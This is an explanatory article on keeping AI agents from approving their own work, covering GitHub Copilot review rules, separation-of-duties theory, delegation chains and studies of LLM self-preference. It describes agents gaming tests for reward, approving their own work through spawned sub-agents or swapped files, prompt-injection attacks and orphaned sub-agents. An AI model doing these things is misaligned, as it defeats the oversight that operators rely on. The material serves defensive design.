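# Separation of producer and verifier roles in AI agent workflows

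## Agent workflows and the older rule against approving one's own work

Separating producer and verifier roles means that when an AI agent writes a code change, a proof or a payment order, someone or something else decides whether the work is good enough to use. Banks applied this rule to clerks long before anyone applied it to software, and computer security researchers took it up in the 1970s and 1980s. The rule is harder to apply to agents than one might expect, and the older texts help explain why.

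### Agents, orchestrators and pipelines

A worker agent is an AI system that uses tools over several steps to carry out an assigned task. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, singles out a short definition from the AI company Anthropic, "a language model that uses tools in a loop". The model opens a file, receives the contents, chooses its next action, and repeats this process until it finishes or gives up. *Work Agents* (2026) describes the same arrangement from the outside, with someone stating what they want, the agent acting, and someone checking the result against the request. The human who sets up, instructs or answers for the workflow is its operator.

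Bigger jobs usually involve an orchestrator, the program or agent that assigns tasks and collects the results. Anthropic built its research product this way, with a lead agent that sends several subagents to search in parallel. When one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, the system is a multi-agent pipeline. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists a pipeline of two as the simplest pattern and among the most common. A generator produces something, and a verifier accepts it or sends it back with feedback. This repeats until the verifier accepts or the loop hits a limit. The same guide warns that a verifier told only to "check whether this is good" will approve everything.

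An artifact is any piece of work that moves through a pipeline and that someone can accept or reject. Anyone who wrote or changed part of it is a producer. A verifier is a person, agent or program whose verdict counts towards accepting it. Someone who only comments on the artifact is not a verifier. *Work Agents* uses "verification" both for the checks an agent makes while working and for the requester's check afterwards. In many workflows, the agent still makes its own checks, but they don't count towards acceptance.

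### One code change, from request to record

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. The payment request times out, the customer's app sends it again, and the shop's payment service stores two transactions. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) uses the same bug to illustrate what a verifier might report. The repair passes through six steps: request, production, check, approval, execution and record.

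The shop keeps its code on GitHub, a platform where developers store code and review each other's changes. One of the shop's developers, the operator in this story, makes the request by writing up the bug and assigning it to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent.

In the production stage, which comes next, the agent edits the payment code, adds tests for retried payments, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version of the code. By default, according to GitHub's documentation, the agent also scans its code for security problems and gets a second opinion from a separate AI reviewer called Copilot code review. It tries to fix any problems found before completing the pull request, but none of these steps counts as acceptance.

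The shop's automated tests run in the check step, but by default they don't start on their own. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the platform treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. Because automated workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, a human has to press a button to start them. The button is a small permission gate, a point at which a proposed action goes ahead, stops, or goes to someone else for a decision. It also slows the agent down, because the agent can't find out whether its tests pass until someone presses it. Administrators have been able to waive this approval since March 2026.

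The shop requires one approving review before a merge, and the operator's own approval of the repair does not count, so a colleague must approve it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that another reviewer must approve, and an alternative wording from GitHub makes clear that the excluded person is whoever asked Copilot for the change. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* is stricter and states that the person who assigned Copilot to the issue cannot approve at all. GitHub already bars authors from approving their own pull requests, and the Copilot rule in effect treats the operator as a co-author. If the shop has switched on the relevant setting and the agent pushes more code after the colleague approves, the approval lapses and the colleague has to review again.

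Execution is the merge, after which the repaired service goes live. The record shows who wrote, reviewed, approved and merged each change. It is an audit trail if someone can use it later to reconstruct those steps.

### Makers, checkers and two keys

In a bank's back office, one clerk, the maker, enters a payment, and a second clerk, the checker, releases it. This practice follows a general rule called separation of duties, under which no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive transaction. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, traces the rule to accounting and financial workflow, and points to a parallel in imperial China, where one department drafted, another reviewed and another executed. AI agents have begun to take over these roles. Jing cites Microsoft guidance that recommends using separate agents at compliance boundaries. In its financial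 services example, one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

The computing version starts with *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that established much of the vocabulary. Authentication is verifying the identity of whoever is making a request. Authorization is granting that party access to something. Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. A role, a term that later systems made standard, is a set of permissions attached to a job, such as reviewer, rather than to a particular person. In the shop, authentication covers the colleague's login, and authorization covers the write permission that makes the colleague's approval count.

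One of the tutorial's eight design principles is "separation of privilege", which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to an observation by Roger Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get at what the lock protects. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. A required review on GitHub works like a two-key lock, with the pull request as one key and the approval as the other.

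David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the accountants' version into computer security in 1987. Military work had concentrated on keeping secrets from leaking, but Clark and Wilson argued that a business worries more about somebody altering the books. In their model, users can change important data only through certified procedures, such as one for posting a payment, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, because someone who could do both could certify a procedure that pays an invented supplier and then run it without anyone's help. In response to the paper, professional societies and US government bodies sponsored a meeting that October, which is covered in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

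The shop does not obviously pass this test. The merge procedure itself needs certifying there, including how many approvals it takes and whose approvals count. A GitHub administrator can change those settings and, according to GitHub, can also merge a pull request that nobody has approved. An administrator who does both is certifying the procedure and also running it.

How much this matters is open to dispute. Nash and Poland examined a commercial product, widely used to protect financial transactions, that enforced a sensible policy with separation of duties but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described a *dynamic* policy from commercial practice, which excludes people based on who did the earlier steps rather than on job titles. GitHub's rule works the same way, so the operator who cannot approve this repair can still approve a colleague's pull request.

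The modern official statement of the rule is control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. An organization must identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and define access authorizations that support the separation. The control's discussion section adds that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. It also notes that violations can span several systems, so checking each system alone will miss some.

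AC-5 mentions only individuals, though its discussion widens this to "individuals or roles". The next control, AC-6 on least privilege, covers users "or processes acting on behalf of users", which is a fair description of a worker agent. A reader can therefore apply AC-5 to agents, but only with some interpretation. NIST has a project under way to adapt the catalogue, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* includes both single-agent and multi-agent systems among its planned use cases. As of late October 2026, the project page had a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no finished guidance for agents.

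### Honest error and fraud

Separation of duties catches honest mistakes, because a second person may notice what the first one missed, and it makes fraud require collusion. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, different people order the goods, record their arrival and authorize the payment, so nobody can pay a fictitious company without an accomplice.

These purposes require different things of the checker. To catch mistakes, the checker has to examine the work carefully and must not be prone to the same mistakes as the maker. Stopping fraud requires a checker outside the maker's control and a check that the maker can't bypass. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a safeguard users can deliberately bypass may prevent accidents but has little value as protection. If the shop merely instructed its agent to ask for a review before merging, but left it able to merge without one, the instruction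 would guard only against accidents.

"Fraud" needs a broader meaning when applied to agents. An agent has no use for stolen money, but an outsider can plant instructions in text that the agent reads, and a dishonest operator can use an agent to push a change through. Sion and April argue that when an agent works until its tests pass, the tests become a reward, and a capable agent can satisfy them without doing what the requester meant. This falls somewhere between an honest mistake and fraud, and a checker who sees only the passing tests would miss it.

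### Where agents strain the rule

The maker and checker are supposed to be different parties, which is obvious with two clerks but needs stating with software. The problem predates language models. GitHub users could have an automated script supply the required approval, then merge a change that no other user had reviewed. In January 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but left the old behaviour on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. Jing quotes an industry analysis that makes the same complaint about agents: a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can route requests through one another, which amounts to self-approval in two steps.

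GitHub's recent changes make this problem relevant to the shop. In August 2026 GitHub began to let Copilot code review handle automatically requested reviews of pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that a Copilot approval can count towards the required number of approvals, where previously it was only a comment. The feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval just as they cancel a human's. The announcement lists no restriction based on who wrote the pull request, so if the shop's administrator turned the feature on, Copilot might well both write the repair and approve it. According to GitHub, the reviewer also takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the instructions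 for its own review.

Whether two Copilot agents count as separate parties depends on what they share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends auditing which agents share a base model, fine-tuning data or prompting strategy, especially where one evaluates another. Sion and April note that two agents on one model have the same training data and biases even when neither sees the other's conversation. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which versions of a program that people had developed independently still failed in correlated ways. Using separate people therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent, and agents may be worse in this respect.

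Agent workflows may be better than human offices at keeping information from a reviewer. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a document-writing system in which one agent checks claims against the source materials and another, which cannot fetch those materials, judges the argument without them. A human office might have a rule against looking at the sources, but a curious reviewer could still ask a colleague about them.

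Human checkers are also harder to add than agents. Each one costs a salary, and a dishonest clerk cannot hire one overnight. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing staff at random for sensitive operations, so that a fraudster could not know in advance whom to recruit, but choosing at random from a pool of identical agents achieves little. Anthropic describes orchestrators that start subagents for a single task and end them once they return a result. That pattern alone would not stop an orchestrator from starting a new verifier after the first one rejects the work. A requirement for two approvals therefore means little without a rule about who may create the approvers. Under the heading of managerial independence, Sion and April propose that the builder's own control loop must not start, configure or stop the verifier. They also point out that people cannot review agents' code line by line at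 the rate agents produce it, which makes it very tempting to hand the review to another agent.

A human checker also answers for the decision, because their name is on the approval and they can lose their job over it. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal" as the unit of accountability inside a computer system and a "user" as the individual who is accountable for what it does. An agent with its own account can be a principal, since the system can log its actions, but it is a poor fit for "user". *Work Agents* does call the agent accountable for its result, but it is hard to see what that could mean beyond having to redo the work. GitHub's approval rule instead places the human who asked for the change on the producer's side. A smaller version of this problem arose with the August update. When a bot's pull request triggers an automatic review, GitHub has no licensed account to attribute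 the review to, so it bills the organization, but this does not settle who is accountable for a bad review.

Anyone who sets up a workflow like the shop's therefore has to settle questions that a bank could largely leave to custom. They have to decide who may verify an artifact when the producer and the available verifiers may run on the same model, and which decisions only a human may make. They also have to decide what record would prove to an outsider, months later, that everyone involved had followed the rule.

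## How permission systems assign authority and exclude producers

A permission system can keep producers from verifying their own work only if it can identify them. In an agent workflow, this requires each agent's identity, its role, the human it acts for, and a list of everyone who contributed to the artifact.

### Identities, roles and the list of contributors

The easiest way to run an agent is under its operator's login. If the shop's coding agent ran that way, nobody could tell later whether the agent or the operator had written a repair to the payment code. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes an authorization framework for agents, therefore requires agents to have their own identities instead of impersonating users. A user then gives an agent permissions by delegation, passing on part of their own authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes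 identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

A system can attach an identity to the human user, to the agent, or to a single task, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Task identities are short-lived, which suits least privilege, but an agent that gets a new identity for every task is no longer linked to its earlier work and could be allowed to verify it. People with several accounts pose the same problem. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) recommended grouping each user's accounts so that the system separates duties between users and not merely between accounts. The same grouping would work for an agent's task identities.

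Roles come from role-based access control (RBAC), a family of systems. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes a version in which administrators assign users to roles, and a user activates some of those roles when starting a session. The proposal limits users to human beings "for simplicity reasons" but notes that the concept could extend to autonomous agents.

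The remaining piece is the set of contributors to an artifact x, written C(x). It starts with x's creator, every edit adds the editor, and names are never removed. In 1990, Nash and Poland's *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* proposed a similar record, a label on each data object with a space for every type of transaction. The system fills each space with the ID of the user who carried out that transaction. The label needs only one name per transaction type, while C(x) has to hold every editor.

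With these data the exclusion rule takes one line:

> Party *a* may verify artifact *x* only if *a* holds the verifier role and *a* ∉ C(x).

An administrator assigns the role in advance, but the set of contributors, C(x), changes during the work, so the system has to look it up when agent *a* tries to approve the artifact. If the system can't establish who contributed, it should fail closed by treating the artifact as unverified. Contributors to code are easy to identify because its version history already lists who changed what. A payment order or a written report may have no such history unless someone sets up a way to record it.

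### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, no party ever holds both roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues write the constraint as a set of roles and a number *n*, where no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. The shop's constraint would be ({producer, verifier}, 2). Larger sets allow looser policies, such as one that bars anyone from holding three of the four purchasing roles.

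Nash and Poland thought this too rigid for a real office. In their example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. When invoices pile up, an idle purchasing officer will enter some, and a supervisor may verify an especially complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice that they entered themselves. Under this arrangement, called dynamic separation, a party may hold both roles but may not use both on the same artifact. The exclusion rule is a form of dynamic separation.

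The objection to static separation has less force with agents because the shop, unlike an office with a fixed number of people, can start another agent in seconds and give it only the reviewing role. *LoopSkill* (2026), a control system for coding agents, works this way. Its reviewer receives the exact artifact that the worker submitted, in a form that nobody can change. The reviewer may inspect the artifact and decide on it but not edit it, so it never joins C(x). As a result, it has to send the work back even for a typo.

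Static separation can also fail when an agent changes roles. If the orchestrator moves an agent from coding to verification while the agent's repair is still waiting for review, the agent can approve its own code even though it never holds both roles at once. Separation can also fail through inheritance. If a lead agent's role inherits the permissions of both the coding role and the reviewing role, the lead agent can do both jobs without being assigned to both. Ferraiolo and colleagues prevent this by applying the constraint to inherited roles as well as assigned ones.

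"Dynamic separation" has several meanings, so buyers should check which one a product uses. In the proposed NIST standard, it limits which roles a user can have active at the same time. An agent could therefore write a repair as producer, drop that role, activate the verifier role and approve its own repair without breaking the constraint. Simon and Zurko collected the variants then in use and added a history-based one. The table below applies each variant to an agent that has written a repair in a workflow with the steps write, verify and merge.

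| Variant | What it forbids | Can the agent approve its own repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Holding both roles | No, unless its role changes midway |
| Simple dynamic | Having both roles active at once | Yes, by switching roles |
| Object-based | Acting twice on the same object | No, but it can't revise the repair either |
| Operational | Holding roles that together cover the whole task | Yes, if it has no permission to merge |
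| History-based | Performing every step of the task on the same object | Yes, if somebody else merges |
| Exclusion rule | Verifying an object one has helped to produce | No |

Nash and Poland's object-based form is stricter than agents need, since a coding agent normally revises its work several times. The history-based form is too lax for any task with more than two steps. The exclusion rule is between the two in strictness.

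Ordinary RBAC cannot express this kind of rule. *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* (Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr, 2003) proves this with the invoice example, in which a supervisor's role permits entering, verifying and authorizing any invoice. RBAC tracks which roles a user has activated, and therefore what the user could do, but not what the user has done. To stop one person from performing two of these operations on the same invoice, the system would have to stop everyone from ever activating the supervisor role. Splitting the role into narrower ones doesn't help as long as there are fewer roles than permissions, and matching their numbers would require something like a separate role for each step on each invoice. The paper instead adds a record of which operation each session carried out on which object. C(x) summarizes such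 a record. A workflow that has roles but no history therefore cannot enforce the exclusion rule, however an administrator assigns the roles.

### A reviewer who edits

Suppose the shop uses two agents on the double-charging bug. Agent A writes the repair, so C(x) = {A}. Agent B holds the verifier role and reviews it. B notices that the new code identifies a repeated payment by its amount and customer, so it would also block someone who buys the same thing twice on purpose. B changes one line so that the code compares order numbers instead. Now C(x) = {A, B}, and B can no longer verify the repair even though it still holds the verifier role. A third party, such as an agent D or a human colleague, has to verify it.

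Even when A wrote two hundred lines and B changed only one, a third reviewer, D, needs to check the whole repair, because lines of code depend on one another. If B vouched for A's lines and D checked only B's, somebody other than the author would have seen every line. But B's change affects how A's tests behave, and no outsider would have judged the repair as a whole. Teams that find a third reviewer too expensive can use the *LoopSkill* arrangement, in which B describes the problem and A fixes it.

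### Why an edit cancels earlier approvals

The order of events matters too. Suppose D had approved A's version before B changed the line. D holds the verifier role and is not in C(x), so the approval satisfies the rule as written, even though only B has looked at B's line. An approval therefore has to name the version it applies to, and each edit has to create a new version with no approvals. With Nash and Poland's label, when a change to the data invalidated earlier steps, the system replaced the users' IDs with a "not yet executed" marker, and somebody had to perform those steps again.

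An attacker can use the same gap deliberately. The Open Source Security Foundation's guidance *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns of a "just-in-time attack", in which someone adds dangerous code to an approved change shortly before the merge.

Jing measured how much it helps to tie approval to exact content. Jing's system stood between an agent and the operating system, and 31 of its test cases involved tampering with an approved action or with the approval itself. In an early version, the approval covered only the description of what the agent meant to do, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file, then swap in another and run it. Two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Jing then had the system record a fingerprint of the file's bytes at approval and compute it again just before execution. The system blocked 61.3% of the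 31 cases without that final check and 90.3% with it. Jing also made each approval valid for a single use, which raised the share of blocked attempts to replay an old approval from 77.8% to 100%.

The GitHub setting that makes approvals lapse works similarly. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that the platform records the diff, the exact set of changes, that a reviewer approved, and cancels the approval if the diff changes. New code in the version that the pull request branched from can also cancel the approval. This is sensible because the same edit can behave differently on top of different code.

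Before the changes in GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), the platform added up approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit, so a change could be merged even if no single pull request had enough. Users could also create the merge on their own machine, add unreviewed changes and push the result. GitHub now counts an approval only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it, and on protected branches it rejects a manually created merge that differs from the one its own system would produce.

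Each cancelled approval requires another review, and these reviews add up when an agent pushes many small commits. As a compromise for complicated pull requests, GitHub offers an option that keeps old approvals but requires approval from someone other than the last person to push. This is weaker than the exclusion rule because the approver may have written part of the code. If A opens the pull request, B changes a line and A then pushes a formatting fix, B's approval would satisfy the option because A pushed last. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals where people worry about somebody "hijacking" an approved pull request.

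### Shared credentials

All of this assumes that each identity belongs to one party, but several automations can share one. In the forum post *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user of the AI code editor Cursor described setting up an automation to approve low-risk pull requests. It could not approve those created by other Cursor automations. The user asked whether creation and review could have different identities, and considered registering a separate GitHub app with its own key to get around the block.

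That workaround is legitimate if the writing and reviewing automations really are separate, because a shared name would then exclude a valid verifier. If one agent controls both keys, the second name hides a violation. The two cases look the same from the names alone. A shared name may block a valid review, but an agent that works under a human's login is more dangerous, because C(x) then lists the human instead of the agent, and the agent may be able to approve the work later under its own name.

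On GitHub, anyone with write permission can set the result of a status check, such as "tests passed", unless the administrator names one app as the only accepted source. A coding agent with a general-purpose key that has write permission could therefore report that its own tests had passed. GitHub's own coding agent has narrower credentials and can only perform simple pushes.

The solution is to give each agent its own identity and withhold credentials from it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials for outside services and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent cannot share or leak them. The rules must also be practical to follow. Nash and Poland observed that if only one authorized person is in the office over lunch and the rules forbid that person to take the next step, staff will borrow passwords. They let a second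 person repeat an earlier step and take over responsibility for it, which frees the first person to act in another capacity. This makes sense when the second person is a clerk who can judge the step and answer for it, but among agents it would be a loophole, since a copy of agent A could take over responsibility for A's code and leave A free to approve it.

A system that cannot identify producers can partly compensate by requiring extra approvals. The commercial device that Nash and Poland studied did not require the clerk who typed in a payment to log in. It required approval from two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, with no members in common. Even if one of the officers had typed in the payment, the other approval came from somebody else. The same arrangement would work for agents if there is one unknown producer, but not if there are two on different teams.

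### Producers that start their own reviewers

An agent that can start other agents can satisfy the exclusion rule while defeating its purpose. For example, A finishes the repair, then starts a sub-agent, A1, and tells it to review the repair. A1 has a new identity and has never touched the code, so it is not in C(x).

The fix is to extend C(x) along the chain of delegation. For each contributor, the system adds every agent the contributor started, directly or through others. It also adds whoever started the contributor, and so on up to the human who made the request. If the operator asked orchestrator O for the repair and O started A, the extended set contains the operator, O, A and A1.

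Agent B, which O started separately, stays outside the set. That is debatable, because O chose B and wrote its instructions. Sion and April require that the builder's control loop not start the verifier, which would rule B out if O counts as part of that loop. A stricter version would exclude every agent that O or the operator started, so the verifier would have to be somebody else's agent or another person. If O edits even one line itself, the milder version also rules B out, because a contributor started it.

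A permission system can exclude a producer's relatives from reviewing its work only if it knows which agent started which. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, begins each child agent's name with its parent's, so a program can read an agent's ancestry from its name alone. When L3M retires an agent, it also retires the agent's descendants. Not every deployment retires descendants, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after their supervisor has stopped. The record of which agent started which therefore has to outlast the parent, or the system will treat an orphaned sub-agent as an independent reviewer.

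*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system in which several parties can authorize a shared agent, and the agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains valid. To exclude producers, a system should instead disqualify a shared reviewer if even one chain leads back to a producer, however many other parties also authorize it.

Delegation tokens can carry this information. A token is data that a program presents to prove what it may do, and an agent's token should name both the human and the agent. Muruaga (2026) notes in *Bounded Agents* that the established OAuth mechanism for exchanging tokens already has fields for this. Nested "act" entries record the chain of acting parties, and a "may_act" entry limits who may act for whom. When A1 pushes a change, the platform could copy every name in the chain into C(x).

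Recording the chain does not reduce the authority that passes along it, and Muruaga's own scheme adds this. It describes an agent's authority by the resources it may touch (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). At each handoff, infrastructure outside the model combines the parent's authority with that of the child's role:

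> (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Delegation can remove permissions and add prohibitions, but not the reverse. If the operator may edit, approve and merge, and the coding role allows editing and running tests, A may only edit, because only editing is in both sets. A cannot start a sub-agent that can approve, because A lacks that permission. An orchestrator that legitimately holds both edit and approve permissions can still start one, so the extended C(x) remains necessary.

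Narrowing can also be harder to get right than the formula suggests. In L3M, a child receives access to its parent's own branches of code, so one level down, its authority can exceed what the human first granted. The correct bound on a descendant's authority has to add those branches at each level.

An agent that can't approve work might also persuade one that can to approve it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which one party gains a privilege through another's. Narrow delegation doesn't prevent it, because the deputy uses authority it properly holds. Looking up C(x) helps if the deputy's approval goes through the same lookup as everyone else's and the artifact's record shows who requested the approval. Fresh checks at each handoff between agents add further protection.

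### Permissions that add up

Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent that can read confidential documents and send outside email can leak the documents, and one that can edit both code and the review settings can merge unreviewed code. Roles control these combinations only coarsely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the customer and the state of the ticket. Permissions based on relationships, such as who owns a file, fit such cases better, but they cannot express whether a sequence of steps stays within an approved purpose.

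Muruaga fixes this with a list, X, of forbidden combinations. A gateway outside the model records the types of action the agent has taken in the current session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Longer forbidden sequences block indirect routes, such as copying a document into another file before sending it.

Muruaga tested the list on InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks on agents that use tools. All 544 data-stealing attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with the full list. When a single pair was removed from the list, 39.9% of them succeeded. The list was much less effective against 510 attacks in which a single permitted action did the damage, 60.4% of which still succeeded. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do ordinary tasks while under attack, the full scheme lowered the share of tasks they completed by 8.6 percentage points when a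 simulated human could grant approvals and by 13.9 when nobody could. Somebody has to think of every pair, although the lists were short, with three to nine pairs per domain.

Adding "edit" and "approve" to the list as a forbidden pair would not implement the exclusion rule correctly. It would be too strict because the list covers types of action, not specific artifacts. An agent that had edited the payment code could not approve an unrelated change to the help pages in the same session. It would also be too weak because the gateway retains nothing after a session ends, so an agent could write the repair in one session and approve it in the next. Of the 24 attack variants that Muruaga designed with full knowledge of the system, the only one that got through split the attack across sessions. C(x) is tied to the artifact, so a new session doesn't clear it. The list remains useful for combinations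 that involve several artifacts, such as code and settings.

### GitHub's rule on the requester's approval

GitHub applies static separation to its coding agent and dynamic separation to people. Copilot cloud agent can push to a single branch and cannot approve or merge any pull request. (Copilot code review is a separate product, whose approvals count if an administrator allows it.)

The person who asked Copilot for a change cannot supply the required approval for it, but GitHub's pages are inconsistent about whether that person can approve it at all. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* already banned the requester from approving during the agent's public preview. A later GitHub page says the requester can approve but the approval won't count toward the required number, and the current review page also says it won't count. The ban still appears on GitHub's general page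 on required reviews and on its page on Copilot's risks, perhaps left over from the earlier version. The result is the same for the shop's merge, which requires one approval, because the operator's approval doesn't count. But a colleague who sees that approval on the page could wrongly assume that somebody independent has read the code.

The rule relies on a workable version of the extended C(x). Copilot writes its commits under its own identity, and GitHub marks the developer who asked for the work as co-author. When an automation starts Copilot on a schedule or in response to an event, there is no immediate requester, so GitHub attributes the pull request to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it. Copilot is following their instructions, even if they set up the automation months earlier and have never seen the change.

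The colleague who reviews the repair can also end up in C(x). GitHub invites reviewers either to push commits to Copilot's branch or to mention Copilot in a comment and ask it for changes. A colleague who pushes a fix is in the position of agent B, and the shop can handle that by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push. That rule doesn't catch a colleague who asks Copilot for the fix, because Copilot makes the last push. GitHub marks that colleague as a co-author, but according to its risk page, GitHub bars only "the user who asked Copilot cloud agent to create a pull request". The colleague could probably request a change from Copilot and then give the required approval.

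Under the exclusion rule, the two-developer shop would need a third developer at that point. The colleague could instead describe the problem in an ordinary comment, and the operator could pass it on to Copilot. This would keep the colleague out of C(x), even if the fix followed the comment word for word.

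## Why a producer's own assessment does not count

The exclusion rule discards the producer's verdict even though it should be well informed. The agent that repaired the shop's payment code has read the bug report, tried fixes that failed and run the tests, while the colleague who reviews the repair starts from the finished diff. But the agent may be biased towards its own work, it may gain from a lenient check, and its verdict may add little to what the work already shows. Fixing one of these three problems often leaves the others in place, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

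### Bias towards its own earlier output

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) started this line of research by showing that GPT-4 could recognize its own text and linking that ability to a preference for it. Approval differs slightly because the agent judges one artifact instead of choosing between two. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this situation by holding an action fixed and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a fresh conversation. In the "previous turn" condition, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the work and rated it in one response. Self-attribution bias is how much more favourable the ratings are in the last two conditions than in the baseline.

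The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, models wrote patches for real GitHub issues and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code to steer models towards insecure patches. They kept the cases where this worked and asked the models how risky the patch was and whether to approve it. Two more tasks involved computer use, such as handling suspicious emails and forwarding confidential documents.

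For the correctness task, Khullar and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The ratings rose mostly for broken patches. In one of the insecure-code settings, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

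Ratings were most inflated when the model had actually written the work. Most of the inflation disappeared when the researchers inserted another model's patch as if the rater had written it. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on other models' patches will therefore overestimate how well it judges its own work. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch changed the average rating by at most about half a point.

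The bias is not universal. When the researchers presented ready-made essays as the models' own work, seven of the ten models judged them more harmful than in the baseline, one by 2.4 points. The tasks were also short, so the size of the effect at the end of a long working session is unclear.

These results suggest that most of the bias comes from the conversation, so a copy of the same model that reads the patch in a fresh conversation should avoid most of it. Bias alone would justify barring the session that wrote the repair from verifying it, but not barring every agent that runs on the same model. Whether such agents share errors is a separate problem. The bias is also a reason not to ask the agent "is this correct?" as a follow-up question, even though answering takes little extra compute once the model has processed the conversation.

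### Labels and hidden authorship

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the authorship label on a piece of work from its real author. To remove any trace of writing style, they had ten models each pick 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, then score the selections on seven-point scales. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences in selection quality and judge generosity, and excluded two judges that scored almost everything similarly.

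The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whoever had made them, and actual authorship had no significant effect. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores under one label and lowered them under the other.

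Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling test on research proposals, which are closer to the reports that agents write. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and an eleventh rewrote them in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised a proposal's scores by 0.20 overall, 0.24 for novelty and 0.21 for excitement. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 and had no reliable effect on expected effectiveness. Whether the judge had actually written the proposal again made no significant difference. If anything, the label made judges slightly stricter about whether a proposal could be carried out, which is closer to what a code reviewer needs to know.

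These results seem to conflict only slightly with the finding that stated authorship barely matters. A shift of 0.2 points would fit within the half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues observed. The shift for story ingredients was larger, perhaps because a label can sway the judge more easily when there is no right answer.

Earlier measurements probably overstated self-preference. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be guessing because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for the replacement nearly as often, favouritism was not the cause. They re-ran four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, and found that the judge's uncertainty accounted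 for about 90% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance, though some bias remained.

Hiding authorship from a reviewer is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and removes the label. The permission system needs the list of contributors, C(x), but the reviewer does not. Removing the name is not enough if the work is still in the conversation that produced it. Hiding authorship also cannot eliminate self-preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a reduction in harmful self-preference after answers were reworded so that judges could not easily recognise their own. Some remained because judges still favoured answers that matched their own beliefs. For example, a model that wrote a bug because it misunderstood retries will still misunderstand them when it reads the patch with no name attached.

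### The incentive to pass

Part of an agent's incentive comes from training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward was for passing tests, training also strengthens ways of passing them without doing the job. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a study by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

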